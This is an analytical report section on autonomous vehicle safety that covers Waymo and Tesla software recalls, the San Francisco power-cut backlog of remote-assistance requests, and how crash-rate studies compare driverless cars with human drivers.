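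Before the second of these recalls, Waymo's cars had at least 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers from 2022 to late 2024. A chain across a driveway is hard to represent in a world model because it belongs to none of the usual classes of road user and is thin, with open space above and below, so it may return only a few lidar points. A stored map can't show whether the chain is currently up, since it may be up at night and down in the morning.

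In the flooding case, by contrast, the world model was good enough, but the software's response to the possible danger was too weak. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on April 20 an empty car on a 40-mile-per-hour road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. While it worked on a permanent fix, Waymo restricted its operating domain to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.

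The construction-zone recall covered 3,871 cars. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into closed zones in Phoenix once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the software failed to recognize the zones, or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company kept the cars off freeways for several weeks and finished updating them on June 29.

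A closed lane is difficult in a different way from a chain. The asphalt is empty, so an occupancy grid that marks it as free is correct. Cones and signs make the lane off-limits, but no sensor can measure a rule, so the software has to infer it and apply it to a stretch of road that otherwise looks ideal for driving. People also drive into closed lanes, particularly at night or behind another driver who has already done it, but it would be unusual for seven separate drivers to do so in one region on one day unless the cones were confusingly arranged.

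The June update was supposed to help the cars recognize construction zones and give them a more suitable priority. In November 2026, Waymo nevertheless issued another recall after its cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the problem, but there was no final remedy, and the cars were again staying off freeways. A second recall that day covered cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Days earlier, California had barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

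An update reliably reaches every car, but it fixes only the cases engineers have understood. Cones, barrels, a sign on a trailer or a patrol car parked at an angle can all mark a closed lane, and software that handles most of these may still fail on one.

### Needless braking

A car can also err by slowing or stopping when the road is clear. In October 2021, Tesla sent out a new test version of FSD that caused false collision warnings and sudden emergency braking in some cars. Tesla was able to withdraw the release within hours because the symptoms appeared almost at once and it could go back to the previous version. It recalled 11,704 vehicles. The school-bus fault took weeks to find because it appeared only when a car encountered a school bus.

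In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in about 416,000 Teslas, after 354 complaints in nine months. Many drivers said their cars had braked hard on highways with nothing in the way. The cars were from the model years when Tesla was dropping radar, so false radar echoes can't have been the only cause of needless braking.

When a car brakes for a shadow, its software may have been overconfident, assigning a high probability to an obstacle that wasn't there, even though the braking looks overcautious from the outside. Software that tracks its uncertainty can respond in proportion to it. Waymo's June update does this in a small way by reducing speed when the car detects that it *may* be in a construction zone.

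Human drivers also brake for shadows, but they rarely brake hard or in the same place as thousands of others. If a particular overpass makes one Tesla brake, it may also make other Teslas with the same software brake in the same light. Drivers behind them would have to learn to leave more room near that overpass.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at intersections and stayed there, some with hazard lights flashing, and added to the traffic jams. The company suspended its service that evening.

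Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, which is also the rule for human drivers. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But before crossing, a car sometimes sent a request for a remote agent to confirm its reading of the intersection, a precaution from the early days of the service. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the cars had to wait for responses.

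In a hypothetical fleet, 20 agents who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars wait only seconds. If requests double to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute and reaches 600 cars after half an hour. A car that asks for help then will wait 15 minutes, which can block a street.

Each car's caution was reasonable on its own, since a car that waits 20 seconds for confirmation from remote staff at one failed light does little harm. But the plan relied on requests arising independently, so that a small staff could handle them one after another, and a power cut made the whole fleet need help within minutes. Human drivers at dark intersections can be hesitant, rude or dangerous, but they don't all depend on the same staff for confirmation.

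Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts, so they could cross dark intersections with less need for confirmation. This reduces the queue but also removes a check, although the agent's wrong answer in Austin three weeks later suggests that the check was less reliable than it seemed.

### What defect files can show

Defect files are good evidence of why a failure happened. Without Waymo's recall report, an outsider watching a car drive past a school bus would probably have guessed that it hadn't detected the flashing lights, and would have recommended better cameras. The files are also good evidence that a failure recurs, because seven cars entering closed lanes on one day can hardly be a coincidence.

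Recall reports have the same weakness as crash investigations, because the company usually writes the explanation. Waymo's reports are short, and the "and/or" in its construction-zone recall leaves open whether the cars failed to recognize the closure or recognized it and drove in anyway. The remedy depends on which happened, since better recognition wouldn't help if the cars had already recognized the closure.

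Defect files are much less useful for measuring how often a failure happens. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to underreporting. Companies can also keep details from the public. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (November 2026) described three more deadly crashes in federal records in which one of Tesla's systems was reported as engaged, and questioned how much anyone can learn from records so heavily redacted. An engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash.

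Even a complete count of crashes wouldn't give a crash rate without the number of miles driven. Nine crashes in 10 million miles of FSD driving in glare, fog and dust would be an alarming one per 1.1 million miles, but nine in a billion miles would be one per 111 million. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode from July 2024 onward, but the request doesn't separate foggy miles from clear ones, and some of the nine crashes happened before that date.

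## Crash statistics for driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo publishes how far its cars drive with nobody at the wheel, so researchers can calculate the cars' crash rate per mile and compare it with that of human drivers. The human rate includes drunk, speeding and distracted drivers, so a driverless car could have a lower crash rate and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

### Factors in human crashes

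Traffic crashes killed 39,254 people in the United States in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million miles driven, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). About 30% of those killed died in crashes involving a driver over the 0.08 blood alcohol limit, and 29% in crashes involving speeding. Deaths in crashes involving distraction fell by 75, or 2.3%, which implies a total of about 3,200, or 8% of all traffic deaths. One death can count in all three groups. NHTSA's early estimate for 2025 is 36,640 deaths, according to CCJ's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025*.

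A factor can be present in a crash without having caused it. If a drunk driver is waiting at a red light and a truck hits the car from behind, any death still counts as alcohol-related. The distraction figure is probably too low, because police can test a driver's blood but have no comparable test for whether the driver was looking at a phone.

An older federal survey covers fatigue and is the source of the claim that human error causes 94% of crashes. From 2005 to 2007, investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes and normally assigned each a single "critical reason". NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2018) reports that they assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%. Of the driver-related reasons, 41% were recognition errors, such as distraction or not looking properly;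 33% were decision errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions; 11% were performance errors, such as overcorrecting; and 7% were failures to perform at all, most commonly because the driver was asleep.

NHTSA says the critical reason is often the last failure in a chain, and warns that it is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. Streetsblog USA (2020) criticizes organizations for citing the figure as proof of human error anyway. If a driver on a wide, badly lit street hits a pedestrian crossing far from the nearest crosswalk, the critical reason may be that the driver did not look carefully, although better lighting or a closer crosswalk might also have prevented the crash.

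The survey also doesn't show that self-driving cars would prevent 94% of crashes. Software doesn't fall asleep or text, but the survey's driver errors include misjudging gaps and making false assumptions about what others will do. The software in the Cruise car that hit a bus in San Francisco, for example, wrongly predicted what the bus would do. The survey also left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., and investigators inspected vehicles only from the outside, so they could have missed internal faults.

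### How IIHS selected comparable crashes

Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact involving an automated car to NHTSA, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with this difference in *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, by reading the companies' reports one by one.

The study started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The study then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as running over small debris. It excluded two more because they had too little text to judge. The remaining 736 incidents involved Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies.

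For each incident, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of exposed sensors and the company name on the side of the car. They always answered "yes" if an airbag had deployed. If someone complained of pain but then left the scene, they considered a police report unlikely. Two of the three researchers had to agree on an answer, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. To be cautious, they counted every "maybe" as a "yes".

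Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of these 159 reportable crashes. They had driven 49.96 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 per million miles. Excluding freeways, human drivers in the same areas had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

This result depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. The 736 incidents include 372 with driverless Waymos, and counting all 372 would give Waymo a rate of 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. But Waymo's rate would match the human one only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139, or 45%, of the 308 Waymo crashes they considered too minor to count. Across all companies, 16% of the incidents they dismissed have police involvement noted in the federal records. If 16% of the 308 belonged in the count,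 Waymo's rate would be about 2.3, still 44% below the human rate.

### Crash types

If driverless cars simply made human errors less often, all types of crash should be less common by roughly the same proportion. They weren't.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
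| Being struck from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% lower | 41% to 74% lower |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 77% lower | 55% to 88% lower |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower | 60% to 94% lower |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The first two rows cover crashes between two vehicles. Each such crash has one vehicle that strikes and one that is struck, so the two human rates are equal. If Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers but in the same ways, their 15 crashes of this type should have split about evenly. Instead, Waymo's cars struck the other vehicle in 2 crashes and were struck in 13. If both roles were equally likely, a split at least this favorable to Waymo would happen only 0.4% of the time.

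Waymo's software monitors the road ahead continuously and is much less prone to inattentional blindness than human drivers, so it makes sense that its cars rarely hit the vehicle in front. Whether a Waymo car is hit from behind depends more on the other driver, and the 40% reduction in those crashes is not statistically significant.

A car can also help cause a crash in which another vehicle hits it. Among 53 reportable front-to-rear crashes across all companies, the automated car was the striking vehicle in three, but Teoh and colleagues judged it the main contributor, or possibly so, in seven. It may therefore have been mainly responsible for at least four crashes in which it was not the striking vehicle. Needless braking would cause crashes of this kind. But if Waymo's cars braked needlessly often enough to outweigh their other advantages, other drivers should hit them more often than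 they hit human-driven cars, and there is no sign of that in the data.

The large reduction in single-vehicle crashes is consistent with the absence of drunk and sleeping drivers. Collisions with fixed objects alone were 85% less common, but Waymo had only one, so the difference is not statistically significant. The higher rate for cyclists is based on just three crashes and is compatible with either a large increase or a large reduction.

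Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types without using mileage, so the study could include every company. A language model sorted the companies' crash descriptions into the categories that NHTSA uses for a national sample of police-reported crashes. The main comparison covered 576 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share among human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. Automated cars rear-ended other vehicles about 0.12 times as often as they were rear-ended, compared with a human ratio of 1. Without Waymo, the largest operator, the ratio was 0.14, so the pattern may extend to other companies, although that figure has a wide interval of 0 to 0.45.

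Automated cars were also stationary at impact much more often. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65% of the automated cars were stationary, compared with 6% of human-driven vehicles. In many of these crashes, another vehicle must therefore have moved into a stopped automated car.

Companies write the crash descriptions themselves, which can affect how others classify a crash. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the language model classified it that way in only seven. Jang attributes this to the companies' wording, and based the rear-end result on the recorded contact areas instead.

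### Differences between cities

Most of the miles in the IIHS study come from Phoenix and San Francisco.

| City | Waymo crashes | Million driverless miles | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.56 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

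The Austin result is almost meaningless, because one fewer crash would have put Waymo's rate there 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above.

The smaller advantage in San Francisco may be partly due to the comparison area. Waymo drove mostly in the city, while the human figures cover a wider region that includes Oakland. If the city's streets have more crashes per mile than the surrounding region, the study understates Waymo's advantage there.

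### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Waymo has published crash figures for 271.3 million driverless miles, more than five times as many as the IIHS study covers. The company estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets.

| Crashes in which someone was injured | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% lower |
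| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% lower |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% lower |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% of those expected for human drivers. The table doesn't show whether the Waymo car hit the other vehicle or was hit by it, but the difference in crash types agrees with the IIHS study. The larger sample also suggests that the higher rate of cyclist crashes in that study was due to chance or to its inclusion of very minor contacts.

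Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about three instead of 58, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

The human crash rates behind these figures include two large adjustments. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so it divides the reported rate by 0.68. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. In Phoenix, the IIHS study puts the human rate at 1.33 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo puts it at 1.95, a gap that the first adjustment alone would explain. In San Francisco, the two figures are 1.27 and 6.71, and the first adjustment would raise 1.27 to only 1.87. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of area and streets. Waymo's cars still have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on both estimates. In San Francisco, they have 76%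 fewer according to the IIHS data and 90% fewer according to Waymo's own calculation.

In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the right human figure for comparison is 3.3. Using 1.9 is another common mistake, and it would make a fleet with an average record look about 1.8 times as dangerous as human drivers.

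Waymo's peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers the first 56.7 million miles. It found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%, and no statistically significant increase in any of 11 crash types. Waymo supplied the mileage, and the crashes came from the reports it must file with NHTSA. The IIHS researchers judged the crashes independently but used the same mileage, so an error in it would make both studies wrong. However, Waymo would need to have overstated its mileage more than threefold to cancel the advantage in the IIHS study.

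Insurance claims provide a partial check, because people outside Waymo file them. Waymo describes a study of 25 million miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than among human drivers. Compared with people driving newer cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

### Dawn, dusk and turns

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, report two conditions in which automated cars did relatively worse than people. They matched each of 548 crashes of highly automated cars in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles that happened within five miles, on the same type of road, and at a similar time of day and day of the week.

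The model estimates how much each feature of a crash raises or lowers the odds that it was the automated car's crash rather than one of the other five. Each feature has a coefficient β, and e^β is its odds ratio. The coefficient for dawn or dusk was 1.658, which gives an odds ratio of 5.25, with an interval of 2.55 to 10.79. The odds ratio for turning was 1.99, with an interval of 1.42 to 2.78. Most other odds ratios were below 1, including 0.34 for rain and 0.46 for rear-end crashes.

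The paper's abstract describes these results as crashes occurring more often at dawn, at dusk or in turns. But the design compares crashes with other crashes, not with miles driven. Suppose automated cars and people each drive the same distance. The automated cars have 100 crashes, ten of them at dusk, and the people have 1,000, including 50 at dusk. The odds ratio for dusk is

(10 / 90) / (50 / 950) = 2.1

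even though the automated cars had only a fifth as many crashes at dusk. A high odds ratio can therefore mean that automated cars have a smaller advantage in those conditions, not that they are more dangerous than people.

The dawn and dusk result also depends on very few crashes. In their supplement, Abdel-Aty and Ding report that 2.55% of the 548 automated-car crashes, or about 14, happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of all the human-driver crashes they collected. Matching can legitimately reverse a simple comparison like this. But they matched crashes by time of day, so most crashes in a set should have happened in similar light, and the estimate depends on the sets in which the light differed.

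The raw share of crashes that involved turning was almost the same for automated cars (10.8%) and human drivers (10.5%). This category includes vehicles stopped in an intersection while waiting to turn. If a cautious automated car waits too long and is hit from behind, the crash would therefore count as a turning crash, and Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest overcaution as one explanation.

Luis Ignacio Hojas, a lecturer at the Polytechnic University of Madrid, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024) that the data were useful but that the statistical approach "blurs the specific problems". He also criticized the paper for not describing the driving systems in detail. This matters because the wider dataset includes automated cars under manual control, which made up 72% of the automated cars that hit a human-driven vehicle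 from behind.

Jang's analysis is the closest later test of the turning result, and it suggests the opposite. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. Jang does not consider the two results directly comparable, because the later study covers only driverless operation and separates this kind of turn from others. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because the federal records do not show how accurately the language model recognized such crashes. Waymo's cars are unlikely to have a general weakness in turning, given their 96% reduction in crashes at intersections, but other companies' cars may have one.

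The finding about dawn and dusk remains unresolved, and the study by Teoh and colleagues can't test it because they grouped those hours with daylight. They found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, but nobody has published what share of either group's miles was driven in the dark.

### Limits of the comparisons

The IIHS study and Waymo's figures leave out freeways, and neither group of cars in Waymo's comparison drove in much snow. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. This suggests Waymo's cars did more of their driving on slow streets, where crashes tend to be less severe. After a recall, Waymo can also withdraw its cars from floods or closed freeways, which removes difficult miles from its record, while many people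 still have to drive there.

Injury rates are harder to compare when some cars have nobody inside to be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty, and 81% of their crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in the share of crashes that caused an injury. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by a similar proportion. Its injury counts also include people outside the car.

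Waymo's crash rates measure its software and remote assistance staff together. If the software has low confidence about an intersection and a remote agent gives the right answer, the trip counts as uneventful. The rates also omit failures that cause no collision, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

Deaths are too rare for firm conclusions. At the human rate in the IIHS study, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crash involvements, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 33% chance of none, which is what the study found. Over 271 million miles, the expected number rises to six, but such a fleet would still have about a 6% chance of two or fewer. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to test deaths separately.

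The confidence intervals also assume that crashes are independent, but a fault in shared software can cause several. Waymo combines results from many software versions, so a low average crash rate over several years is limited evidence that a new release is safe.

The average human crash rate doesn't show how well a careful person drives. To match Waymo's rate in the IIHS study, sober and attentive drivers would have to crash 68% less often than the average driver. Researchers can't check whether they do, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

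The rates cover only Waymo. Cruise had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the study period, but IIHS didn't have the mileage data to calculate a rate. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.
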